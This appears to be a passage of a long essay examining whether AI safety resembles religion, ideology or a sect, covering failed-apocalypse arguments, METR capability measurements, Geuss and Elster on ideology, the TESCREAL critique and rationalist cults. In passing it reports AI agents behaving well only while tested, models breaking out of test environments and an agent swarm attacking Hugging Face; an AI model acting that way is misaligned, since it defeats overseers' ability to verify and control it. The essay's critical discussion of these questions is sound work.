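Moynihan takes his main idea from a dispute between two German philosophers. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was only a secular form of the Christian expectation of the end times, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people had come to believe in progress because the apocalypse kept not happening, and they gradually began to see history as something they made themselves through their own discoveries. But Christianity had also taught them to expect an answer to the question of what history is for, and they stretched the idea of progress until it seemed to supply one. Blumenberg thought belief in progress was legitimate as long as people didn't use it to answer that question.

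Applied to AI, this separates the fear of losing control of a powerful machine, which may be sound, from the hope that an aligned machine will settle every human question for good. Moynihan thinks the religious inheritance does harm through that hope, because people who believe a perfect and permanent answer is within reach may want to lock it in without debate. He wants to make the world "survivable rather than solved". Like Geraci, he distinguishes extinction from apocalypse, because extinction leaves a universe with nobody in it who cares about morality. He now suspects that he stretched the idea too far at the end of his 2020 book on the history of thinking about extinction.

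The origin of a belief does matter when a person has nothing else to go on. A man who thinks a bridge is unsafe only because his grandmother dreamed it should change his mind when he finds out about the dream, but the dream is irrelevant to someone who has read the engineer's report. Many people who worry about AI are somewhere in between. They have read some of the arguments and take the rest on trust from people they admire. For the part they take on trust, it matters a good deal whether those people got their fear from evidence or from a story they grew up with.

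### The record of failed apocalypses

A better argument is about track records, and pointing out the genetic fallacy does not answer it. People have repeatedly and wrongly predicted the end of the world, so a new prediction of the same kind should start with poor odds. Ryan Briggs (2022) made this argument to effective altruists on their own forum, in *The AI messiah*. He imagined a man who announces that God is coming, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20. If people are unprepared, they will all die, or worse. If they are prepared, they will have heaven on earth and their descendants may fill the galaxy. Briggs said that most arguments for spending heavily on alignment have this form, and that he gave such arguments almost no weight. Surveys of experts would not change his mind much either, since followers of earlier prophets could also have cited their experts.

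Several readers replied that Briggs had chosen the wrong class of predictions. One offered three other examples: a physicist in 1942 who says that atomic weapons are coming, a doctor in January 2020 who wants to lock down a province over a new disease, and a scout in 1519 who tells the Aztec court about white men in giant boats. All three might have sounded unhinged, but they were worth listening to. Briggs answered that he meant a narrower class, predictions that a godlike creature is coming and that our conduct beforehand will decide between paradise and ruin. Another reader thought that the Aztecs fit even this description fairly well, at least on the side of ruin, but could think of hardly any cases of paradise.

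No rule determines which class of past predictions is the right comparison, but some choices are more sensible than others. Past failures are informative about a new prediction when the new predictor uses the same method. William Miller calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by 1844, and his failure is a reason to doubt the next person who calculates from Daniel. It is almost no evidence against someone who extrapolates from tests of software. The relevant record for that person is AI forecasting, which was also poor for decades. In 1973 James Lighthill told the British research council that the field had disappointed its own workers, and Japan's costly Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without the thinking machines its founders had hoped for. Until a few years ago, this record was a much better reason for doubt than the failure of religious prophecies.

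The record of failed religious predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. If most messianic predictions descend from Christianity, as another of the replies suggested, then a hundred failures amount to far fewer than a hundred independent trials. And nobody could ever have recorded a correct prediction of human extinction. Every surviving civilization will find that all past warnings of its extinction were false, whether the warnings were unfounded or the civilization was lucky. This argument applies only to extinction. People survive famines and economic collapses and can record correct predictions of them, so failed predictions of those disasters count in full.

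Briggs later refined his position in the comments. He was still just as sure that messianic claims about AI were very likely wrong. But he thought people from cultures that were Abrahamic, or strongly influenced by Abrahamic thinking, might be using messianic language to express their hopes and fears about AI. He warned against treating his argument as a reason for complacency.

### How much should the tone count?

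Some invented numbers show how strong the argument is. Imagine 1,000 warnings of disaster, of which 100 are true, so that a warning picked at random has a 10% chance of being true. Suppose 90% of the false ones sound apocalyptic, and so do 70% of the true ones. That makes 810 false warnings and 70 true ones with an apocalyptic tone. A person who hears the tone and knows nothing else should put the chance that the warning is true at 70 out of 880:

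(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.08

The tone has lowered the estimated risk from 10% to about 8%, so defenders are wrong if they say it counts for nothing. But hardly anyone who would refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing would board one with an 8% chance.

The effect is small because true warnings of enormous disasters also tend to sound apocalyptic. Robert Oppenheimer quoted the Bhagavad Gita to describe the atomic bomb, which was a real danger. With the same numbers, a calm warning is more informative than an apocalyptic one. Only 30 true warnings and 90 false ones sound calm, so hearing a calm warning should raise the estimate to 25%.

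The critics' evidence would be much stronger if true warnings rarely sounded apocalyptic. If only 10% of them did, the apocalyptic-sounding warnings would include 10 true ones and 810 false ones, and the estimated risk would fall to about 1.2%. To show that true warnings rarely sound apocalyptic, a critic would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew how they turned out, because someone picking examples afterwards can too easily remember the cranks and overlook engineers whose frightened warnings were correct.

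Critics could also look for signs that separate true from false warnings better than tone does. People have more reason to doubt a prophet who relies on private revelation, can't say what would change his mind, or moves the date after every failure without learning from it than one who merely talks about the end of the world. Critics can check whether AI forecasters revise their dates in this way.

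Even the drop to 8% assumes that the listener knows only the tone. Someone who arrived at 10% after studying the case, including the odd beliefs of the people making it, has already taken the tone into account, so lowering the estimate again would count it twice. A reply to Briggs made a related point with the example of an incurable optimist who says the weather is lovely. His temperament is a reason to doubt him over the telephone, but not when you are standing next to him and can see the sunshine yourself.

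### What people can now observe

That reply assumes there is something to look at. In the same discussion, another reader asked what we should think if the man who says a god is approaching could show that prayer worked. Anyone who learned the rituals would get real benefits, companies would make billions from industrialized prayer, and the prayers would become easier and more effective every year. In that case, the reader said, we should take his claim very seriously.

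The evidence for this difference is much stronger now than when Briggs was writing. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks. It then estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

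METR has had trouble keeping up as models have improved. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so it needed longer ones. The LessWrong post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing.

Evidence from mathematics depends even less on trust. In September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Once a proof is public, any mathematician who can follow it can check it line by line, without relying on anything OpenAI says about itself.

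So critics can no longer say that machines which outdo experts at hard intellectual work are imaginary. Lighthill's disappointment was a fair reason to expect little from AI in 1973, but it isn't an argument against a proof that exists. A machine that far exceeds people at nearly everything and is beyond their control remains hypothetical.

People disagree about how much these measurements show. A time horizon of ten hours, for example, would mean that a model fails half the tasks of that length, and it would be weak evidence about work unlike the tasks in the test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing METR's chart as though it showed that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but they mostly covered programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers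 in those subjects automatically, which makes it easy to train a model by rewarding correct ones, so progress elsewhere may be slower.

None of this shows that AI will kill everyone. To do that, a system would also need to pursue something that conflicts with human survival, escape the people trying to control it, and find a way to defeat them. A mathematical proof is not evidence about any of these, or about whether AI could bring salvation through longer lives or uploaded minds. Even a machine that could settle any question in mathematics would need laboratories, patients and years of trials to find out whether a drug slows aging, and uploading a mind might be impossible however intelligent the machine is.

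In Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says people might coexist with AI systems indefinitely, and even flourish, if engineers learn to build safety into them from the beginning. But he also describes a threshold before the actual loss of control, when the time left becomes shorter than the time needed to learn how to keep control. Most of the people he talks to think we have already passed it. This is informed opinion, and METR's chart can support only the part about how much time is left, because nobody has a comparable chart for progress on control.

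The measurements also don't show that a single machine will dominate the future. In *AGI Is Sacred*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that people treat AGI with religious reverence and so neglect a less dramatic scenario, in which many specialized systems, built by competing organizations, improve at roughly the pace of the past seventy years. The steady pace has not held up well, and today's leading models are far from specialized, but there is competition, with several companies selling models of similar ability. The comparison with religion is useful here even to someone who takes the danger seriously, because a reader raised on stories of a single god or devil may find a single superintelligence more plausible than the evidence warrants.

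### What Christians make of the warnings

People who know prophecy well don't necessarily dismiss a warning because it sounds like prophecy. A week after Coxon's resignation, the evangelical theologian Russell Moore published *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* in *Christianity Today* (Moore, 2026). He separates the character of the messengers from the truth of their message, and asks why no one cares that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree that their systems are almost beyond human control.

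Their agreement is worth something because they are rivals, but less than agreement among independent scientists would be, because these men are all in the same business. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, says technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. If so, that is a reason to doubt that these men will accept restrictions, but it isn't evidence about whether they are mistaken about their machines.

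One can also act on a warning without believing it. In Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, a writer who doubts that AGI will kill everyone imagines a neighbor, Tom, who says that his chemistry experiments might kill everybody in the building. Tom may be lying, but his warning is reason enough to call 911. The analogy justifies inspecting Tom's apartment but not evacuating the city. How far to go beyond an inspection depends, again, on how likely the experiments are to kill people.

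Other Christians were less impressed than Moore. In interviews for Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, Gavin Merrifield of Christians in Science was "a little cynical" about companies that became cautious just as their proposed share prices looked shaky. The biophysicist David Watts called the inevitability of superintelligence a myth based on a materialist worldview. He also pointed out that robots need electricity and that humanity lived without it for millennia. This suggests that some people would survive even a very bad outcome, but billions now depend on electricity for food and water, so it offers little reassurance about disasters short of extinction.

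John Wyatt, a research scientist in the AI Christian Partnership, thought talk of human extinction "seems overblown", but he had little doubt that increasingly powerful agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of malicious people. In July a swarm of AI agents had already launched an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

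## In what sense could AI safety be an ideology?

People use the word "ideology" in several senses, not all of them critical. In the critical sense, every ideology involves some distortion, so calling AI safety an ideology in that sense is a more serious charge than calling it a religion.

The French philosopher Destutt de Tracy coined "ideology" during the Reign of Terror as the name for a new science of ideas. Napoleon turned it into an insult. In his introduction to the anthology *Ideology*, Terry Eagleton (1994) recounts that Napoleon called Tracy's circle "dreamers" and "windbags" and blamed them for his defeat in Russia. Conservative thinkers took up this hostile use and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applied the word to deliberate efforts to reform traditions and beliefs. On the left, it usually means beliefs that help sustain an unjust order. A conservative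 who calls a ban on superintelligence ideological is therefore making a different accusation from a union organizer who calls OpenAI's mission statement ideological.

In a 1981 text that Eagleton reprints, the philosopher Raymond Geuss starts with a neutral sense of "ideology", in which every group has one because every group has beliefs. In this sense AI safety has an ideology, and so does cardiology. Geuss also discusses the sociologist Daniel Bell, who called a passionately held set of beliefs that aims to transform a whole way of life a "total ideology". Geuss objects that this definition makes it too easy for liberals to deny having an ideology, since they aren't currently asking for radical change. A similar problem arises with AI, because a demand to stop building superintelligence sounds radical while building it is treated as normal, even though building it would change people's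 lives far more.

### Geuss's three senses

Geuss then describes three ways a set of beliefs could be ideological in the bad sense: the beliefs are false or badly supported (the epistemic sense), they serve a bad function (the functional sense), or they have a tainted origin (the genetic sense).

Geuss reserves epistemic criticism for particular kinds of error, such as taking one group's interest for everyone's, or taking something people do for a natural process outside their control. Another is failing to notice that a belief is self-fulfilling. If employers think the members of some group are lazy and treat them accordingly, that treatment may make them lazy. Geuss sees nothing wrong with holding a self-fulfilling belief as long as you know it is one.

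The belief about AI that best fits this description is that someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does. If every company reasons the way Coxon described, each gives the others reason to think the same. The race is real, but it consists of people's decisions, and an executive who talks about it as if it were a natural event makes two of Geuss's mistakes at once. The belief that superintelligence could kill everyone is different, because fearing a machine does not make it dangerous unless fear of a rival's machine leads people to rush to build their own.

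Functional criticism is about what beliefs do, above all whether they support domination. Geuss distinguishes between stabilizing a regime and justifying it. People who think their rulers are ruthless and unbeatable won't rebel, but they don't think the rulers are in the right. Similarly, someone convinced that nobody can stop superintelligence may not bother to write to a legislator, even if they think no company has the right to build it. Beliefs, even true ones, can also support domination by diverting attention from a conflict. But a belief isn't objectionable for supporting unequal power unless the inequality is itself unjust or unnecessary. For example, pilots' belief that crowded skies are dangerous supports the power of air traffic controllers, which is just and necessary.

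If a belief can be true and still serve a bad function, it is unclear why anyone should call it a delusion. Geuss answers that it is one only if people would give it up once they learned what function it served. If an Anthropic researcher learned that her fear of AI helps the company raise money, this would give her no reason to be less afraid, but it might well make her doubt that working there is the responsible thing to do. Coxon was still afraid after he resigned, so by Geuss's test, whatever belief had kept him in his job is a better candidate for an ideology than his fear.

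Genetic criticism risks committing the genetic fallacy, but Geuss tries to defend it in one kind of case, where people hold a belief only because of a motive they could not admit to. If they did admit to it, they would see that they had no reason to hold the belief. He contrasts this with someone who behaves well out of vanity and can admit the vanity without concluding that the behavior was wrong. Genetic criticism of AI safety would therefore work only if its supporters had no good reasons for their views, and a critic can't show this without examining their reasons. Geuss thinks the interesting theories of ideology connect at least two of the three senses.

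### Elster's missing mechanism

Many functional theories also claim that ideologies exist because they support unjust social orders, as Buchanan and Levinson (2025) explain in *Theories of Ideology*. The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster criticized this reasoning in a 1982 essay, which Eagleton also reprints. The benefit of a belief comes after people have adopted it, so the benefit can't explain why the belief persists unless some feedback mechanism connects the two.

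Elster usually found such a mechanism hard to imagine, but he gave one example. Theories in the social sciences are often hard to test, so funders can decide which ones survive without anyone lying. Ten economists might believe ten different theories of banking, and a bank might endow professorships for the two it likes. A generation later, most students would have learned those two.

Without a mechanism like this, a functional theory shows only that a belief is convenient for someone. Roberts (2024) is harsher in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, calling one recent account, on which ideology obscures people's political agency and so serves the system of power, "worthless" because it has no basis in a realistic analysis of exploitation or domination.

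Elster also argued that people's interests often distort their beliefs in ways that don't serve those interests. An employee who wants a promotion may convince himself that it is coming and then lose it by acting too confident. Other distortions come from a person's position rather than his interests. Elster's example is a manufacturer who wrongly says that a general tax increase will raise the general level of prices, because in his own business he passes on taxes like any other cost. AI researchers may be making a similar mistake. They solve problems with intelligence all day, so they may expect a more intelligent machine to end hunger if it is friendly and to defeat any army if it is not. A critic who looked only for financial motives would miss this error, because it would come from the researchers' work.

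Even if we found the distortion, the belief might still be well supported. Thomas Malthus held that an economy needs people who consume without producing. Keynes thought Malthus had good economic reasons for this, while Marx thought Malthus wanted to justify the class he belonged to. Elster points out that even if there were good reasons for the belief, Malthus may not have held it because of them. Self-interest may likewise lead an AI executive to believe that his competitors' models are dangerous, and the belief may still be true.

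### Gebru and Torres's two arguments

The best-known attempt to identify an ideology behind AI is the TESCREAL paper, which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Gebru is a computer scientist who studied bias in AI at Google and says the company fired her over her concerns about language models. In a summary titled *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), the human rights consultant Anuja Jaiswal writes that Gebru and Torres drew on writings by leading figures in the field, investigative reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

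The acronym TESCREAL began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru, Torres says that people like the philosopher Nick Bostrom had ties to so many movements that listing them for each person became unmanageable. Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the group. Extropianism was the first organized form of transhumanism, in the 1990s. Singularitarianism emphasizes the moment when machines begin to improve themselves, and cosmism adds the colonization and re-engineering of space. The other movements are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

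The paper makes two independent arguments, one of which is about engineering. Engineers normally test a product against its intended use, so a bridge has a maximum load and a drug has an approved dose for a particular condition. AGI has no intended use, because it is supposed to do everything, and its builders don't agree on what it is. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which would be little help to someone writing a safety test. Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped and thus unsafe". They conclude that nobody can build AGI safely, and that researchers should make systems with well-defined uses.

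The other argument traces today's AI companies back to eugenics. Francis Galton and his followers wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging or preventing others. According to Torres, some twentieth-century eugenicists then asked why they should stop at perfecting humanity if they could create a superior species. The biologist Julian Huxley, an outspoken eugenicist, popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Later, genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation, and a second wave of eugenics followed. Transhumanists such as Ben Goertzel, whom Torres credits with naming AGI, went on to promote it. Religion News Service connects this history to today's companies, reporting that Altman has said Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI and that backers tied to effective altruism provided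 early money for Anthropic. Gebru had expected a roundabout connection and was surprised to find what she calls "a direct link to eugenics".

Gebru and Torres say that the prejudices also survived, pointing to a preoccupation with IQ and support for the work of Charles Murray, a co-author of *The Bell Curve*. In *What is TESCREALism?*, Morris was especially shocked by their report that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a way of rating people's "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", based partly on IQ. Finally, DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, accuses the movement of building systems that harm marginalized groups and of using the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

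The steps belong to different senses of "ideology", and different evidence would count against each of them.

| Step | Geuss's sense | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests need a defined use, and AGI has none | Epistemic | Informative tests that don't depend on a particular use |
| So nobody can support the claim that an AGI is safe | Epistemic | Another way to gain confidence in a general system, such as a proof about its behavior |
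| Eugenicists developed transhumanism | Genetic | Little, since Huxley was both a eugenicist and a transhumanist |
| Transhumanism and its offshoots drive the pursuit of AGI | Genetic | Important builders of AI who got the goal elsewhere |
| Eugenic prejudices persist among the builders | Epistemic, because the prejudices are false | A survey finding them no more common there than in similar professions |
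| Talk of safety helps companies evade accountability | Functional | Cases in which such talk brought companies more scrutiny |

### Testing a machine with no fixed purpose

The engineering argument starts from a premise that is too strong. Toxicologists test a solvent without knowing everything its buyers will do with it, because they can choose a harm to look for instead of a use. AI evaluators do the same when they check whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, write working malware, or give worse advice to someone with a foreign name. If it does any of these things even once, they have shown that it can, whatever its makers intended it for. METR's time horizons also don't depend on a model having one purpose, because a model that finishes some programming tasks that take a person a day can do at least that much.

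Showing that a model won't do something is much harder. Suppose evaluators try 3,000 harmful requests, picked at random from all those that users make, and the model refuses every one. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, comes from

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.001

So the model might still comply with one harmful request in a thousand. If people made a million such requests a day, it could fail up to 1,000 times a day, even after a perfect test score.

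The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, and here Gebru and Torres have a good point. A company that sells software for sorting job applications can test it on last year's applications. Nobody has a comparable sample for a general-purpose model, because next month someone may connect it to hospital records or write to it in a language the evaluators never tried, so even the figure of one in a thousand is a guess. Gebru and Torres add that the training data for such models is so vast that developers are less likely to document or understand it, which makes failures harder to predict.

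Using a general model for one particular task solves part of this problem. A hospital that uses one only to summarize discharge letters can test it on those letters. Gebru and Torres want "well-defined, well-scoped systems", and developers can build many of these on top of general models. But the hospital's tests protect only its own patients, and someone else can still use the same model for fraud.

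Whether society should give up general models depends partly on how useful they are. A month after the paper appeared, Morris complained that the quest for AGI had produced "hallucinating chatbots" instead of widespread automated cancer screening, and thought there was a good chance that the pursuit was a dead end. That became harder to believe after an OpenAI model proved one of the Millennium Prize problems. The models' benefits don't make them easier to test, but they do mean that society would lose more by abandoning them than it seemed in 2024.

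Some of the people Gebru criticizes agree with her about testing. In the Truthdig conversation, she laments that Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, went into "full-blown Doomer mode". Yet in a paper in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and Bengio urge governments to prepare for AI systems that "cannot be safely tested". They worry that an agent capable enough to recognize a test could behave well until the test was over, and that giving it enough freedom to find out what it would really do could itself be dangerous. This concern has become less hypothetical since they wrote, because models broke out of their test environments last summer.

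The engineering argument counts against executives' promises of a safe superintelligence for all humanity, but not against the fear of superintelligence, because being unable to test a machine makes it more frightening.

### How much the ancestry matters

Some critics of the ideologies that the paper targets also doubt its genealogical argument. Morris calls the paper an invaluable map of these ideologies and thinks they lead back to the death camps, but finds the link between eugenics and AI as means of improving humanity "underexplored, and maybe strained". Morris points out that people have always imagined progress, so a wish to improve humanity needn't come from Galton.

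Van Geuns's point in The Immanent Frame that eugenics has many descendants also applies to the critics' own work. People who audit hiring software for racial bias use the statistical measure of correlation, which Galton devised. If descent from eugenics discredited AGI, it would also discredit these audits.

Torres could fairly answer that auditors inherited only a tool, while transhumanists inherited a goal. Torres says that scholars uncontroversially regard transhumanism as a form of eugenics, called "liberal" because it leaves the decisions to individuals. Whether the same moral objections apply to it depends on what was wrong with the older eugenics. American states forcibly sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, which is not comparable to a woman choosing gene therapy for herself. Torres expects liberal eugenics to restrict people's freedom in practice, and there are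 arguments for that view. But all of this concerns plans to enhance human beings. An evaluator who checks whether a chatbot lies about its instructions does not share that goal or any guilt attached to it.

Gebru's remarks support the philosopher Seth Lazar's complaint about omitted parts of AI's history. She told the Truthdig audience that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who worked for decades on the neural networks behind today's models, had not belonged to the bundle. Their field, she said, merged with it later through companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. Transhumanism may explain why some founders wanted AGI, but not where much of the technology came from.

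Gebru attributes Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and links Hinton's views to his former student Ilya Sutskever. Both explanations concern where the men's views came from, and neither addresses the reasons they give. They also make her theory hard to test, because an outsider who comes to fear AI counts as another person the bundle has influenced. She mentions that Bengio's brother, her former manager, holds the opposite view. Since the brothers share a profession and still disagree, their backgrounds are unlikely to show which of them is right.

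Lazar also told Religion News Service that the theory has had little serious discussion because Gebru and Torres "attack anyone who disagrees with them" on social media. Torres replied that the theory is still fairly new and that more people are using it. Torres also said that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that people have good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and often racist. These replies don't address the complaint about omissions, though rudeness on social media wouldn't make the theory wrong.

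Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* makes the most detailed reply, arguing that people can share premises without sharing a program. Brennan imagines explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both want citizens to choose their leaders and the same laws to apply to everyone. It would help to tell the peasant about liberal democracy, but not to say that the two parties have the same program. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise share some premises, such as that there is nothing unique about human minds and that our descendants should spread through space. From these premises, Yudkowsky concludes that everyone should stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are to blame for the deaths of sick children.

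Brennan grants that the acronym helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state, but thinks it is a mistake to treat anyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs as accepting all of them. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. In *Against Contractionism*, a futurist writing in Mindplex Magazine similarly compares the label to the joke that everyone from Aberdeen is stingy. Both writers are close to the communities they defend, but readers can check Brennan's examples.

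Torres answers that such quarrels are like family disputes, which "can be vicious" although the relatives agree on nearly everything else. At the Truthdig event, Torres attributed the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists to their different estimates of how likely AGI is to kill everybody. That is a large difference, because two people who both want AGI will give opposite advice about building it if only one of them expects disaster. Judged by their advice, Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is, since Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

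Torres's case against longtermism depends on the same probability. Longtermists have estimated that the reachable universe could hold 10^58 future people, and Gebru remembers someone telling her more than ten years ago that even a minute chance of an AI catastrophe therefore outweighs everything else. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, too few to reorganize the world's priorities around unless future people are counted. At Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, the expected toll is over 800 million people alive today, so the argument no longer depends on future people. Brennan says that hardly anyone has devoted their life to AI risk because of a one-in-a-billion chance, and that the real disagreement with Torres is about facts. Someone who rejects longtermism completely still has to decide whether 10% is a reasonable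 estimate.

### Safety as an excuse

The last step of the genealogy, that talk of safety lets companies escape accountability, doesn't depend on the earlier ones. A company could answer questions about its data or its workers by talking about extinction even if its founders had never heard of Galton. Another objection by Gebru and Torres doesn't depend on the genealogy either. The Immanent Frame reports that they see danger in alignment itself, because the systems would follow the values of the Silicon Valley engineers who build them. This is one of the epistemic errors Geuss describes, mistaking a small group's interest for everyone's, and it would be an error whatever the engineers' intellectual ancestry.

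Gebru has also proposed something close to the mechanism that Elster asked for. She told Truthdig that these beliefs suit the billionaires who fund the movement, because it tells them that they are important and smart and that humanity needs their help, not that they shouldn't be billionaires or should give their money to people who need it today. If donors prefer ideas that flatter them, and nobody can easily test those ideas, the flattering ones will spread even if everyone involved is honest. This explanation is plausible for money that goes to companies, but less so for donations to groups that want the companies to stop, such as the Future of Life Institute, which the billionaire investor Jaan Tallinn co-founded. Someone could test the explanation by checking what happened to the grants of researchers who changed their minds about the danger.

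The mechanism would explain why the beliefs spread, but showing that they help anyone evade accountability takes more evidence. Gebru's example is Hinton, who she says was asked on CNN about her concerns and called them minuscule next to his own. That shows how he ranks the dangers, and someone facing the harms she had warned about might reasonably find it insulting. It would be better evidence if a regulator had dropped an inquiry into a company's treatment of its workers after hearing about extinction, or if a court had excused some harm because the defendant was working to prevent extinction. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a claim that is easier to support, that companies use the promise of AGI to attract investment, but the promise of a powerful product can attract investors even without any talk of safety.

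Buchanan and Levinson ask how critics of ideology, living in a society full of ideological distortion, can know that their own criticism is free of it. Elster's mechanism applies to Gebru's institute too, since it also needs donors, and some of them may like to hear Silicon Valley condemned. Buchanan and Levinson suggest studying people who did see through the beliefs around them, such as the first British abolitionists. Buchanan has found that such pioneers tended to be privileged enough to dissent without suffering too much for it. Coxon, who could probably find another job within a week, is in that position. The Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's disturbing outputs were not, and Gebru recalls one of them saying that he had lost his family because of five months of that work.

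## Does the AI safety community behave like a sect or like a research field?

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, a technology researcher then at Princeton, thought funding might be shaping AI safety much as Elster's imaginary bank shaped economics by choosing which professors to pay. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who later went to prison for fraud, was funding the field through a foundation, the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed had been running into this community since graduate school at Berkeley. She explains in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that she expected the money to give a small, tight-knit group much more influence.

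She and Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang started with the fund's grants and expanded their research from there. Their paper appeared alongside Gebru and Torres's in *First Monday*'s 2024 special issue, *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. She and her coauthors call AI safety an "epistemic community", whose members share both moral values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, the research center where they worked, they studied four areas in which the community recruits people and produces its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

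### How the ideas spread

The career advice website 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and lists jobs that address them. A student who has just heard that AI might kill everyone can find out the same afternoon which program to apply to. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that some newcomers are confused by the arguments but accept the conclusions anyway. Ahmed points out in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the field is no longer neglected, so by the website's formula its priority should have fallen as funding grew, unless the danger grew at least as fast.

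People post AI safety research on forums without peer review and build on one another's work quickly, because they think the matter is urgent. So a guess in one post can become the premise of many others before any outsider has read it.

Forecasting turns a vague fear into a number, and the number is easier to repeat than the reasons for it. Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer, hosting a forum on AI, went around the room asking people for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. But when someone publishes a forecast with a date, others can also check on that date whether it was wrong.

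Research papers leave out the moral motive, so a computer science professor can run a safety experiment on a language model without sharing the worry about the end of the world that prompted it. Some FTX grants paid for professors to skip a semester of teaching, and Ahmed says the professors thought of the money as just a grant and didn't ask what ideological project was behind it. Molly Crockett asked her whether the community had a culture of disclosure, like the one for research funded by tobacco companies. Ahmed said she had seen forum users advise one another not to mention effective altruism, but she didn't say how many such posts there were. Hiding a funder is a fault, but a professor who doesn't share the funder's beliefs is a useful check on those beliefs.

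The arguments a prize attracts depend on what its sponsor asks for. The AI Safety Arguments Competition of 2022 offered $20,000 for short, persuasive statements of the danger, which rewards a good slogan whether or not it is sound. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, later held an AI Worldviews Contest that invited people to change its mind. One winning entry, "'Dissolving' AI Risk" on the funding site Manifund, argued that the usual estimates hide how likely a low-risk future is.

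Ahmed has since added journalism to the list. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that philanthropists pay to place fellows in newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. Readers may mistake their views for the consensus of the field.

Other fields do much the same. Cancer research, for example, has its own charities, fellowships, survival forecasts and prizes. Ahmed and her colleagues described the AI safety community in detail but didn't compare it with others, so their study can show how it recruits and persuades, but not whether it is unusually closed.

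### Groups that did become sects

Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, guesses that people associate five to ten traits with cults and start calling a group "cult-y" when it has three or four. Unusual beliefs and an admired founder are two of them, but many physics departments have had both. A group's behavior when something goes wrong is more informative. Unlike members of a closed sect, members of a working research field ignore the founder when he is wrong instead of waiting to be told what to think, and they can leave without losing their friends or livelihood. They can make a career out of criticism instead of being punished for it, they let outsiders check their claims, and they drop theories that fail.

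The rationalist movement has produced some groups that behave like sects. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an essay in *Asterisk*, Brennan interviewed ten people connected with such groups and counted perhaps half a dozen groups, some of them harmless. Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, used a framework based partly on a roleplaying game, and its leader had great control over members because he supposedly understood the framework best. He taught them that everyone outside the group was selfish and deceitful. One former member thought this teaching did more harm than the sexual violations or the pressure to take drugs.

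No single person was to blame for what happened at Leverage Research. Its researchers developed a theory of the whole mind and tried to live by it, "debugging" one another in sessions that lasted for hours. They began using "demons" as a metaphor for thoughts that pass between people. Many came to believe in the occult more literally, and eventually rival factions fought each other with rituals.

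The worst case is the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists whom Brennan links to six violent deaths. Brennan thinks the group's beliefs caused the harm, whereas scholars of abusive groups often treat beliefs as an excuse for a leader's control. For years the Zizians had defended an obscure version of decision theory under which one should always escalate when threatened. The man accused of murdering a witness against them apparently had little contact with their leader beyond reading her blog. The Ruffian reports that most rationalists are appalled by the group.

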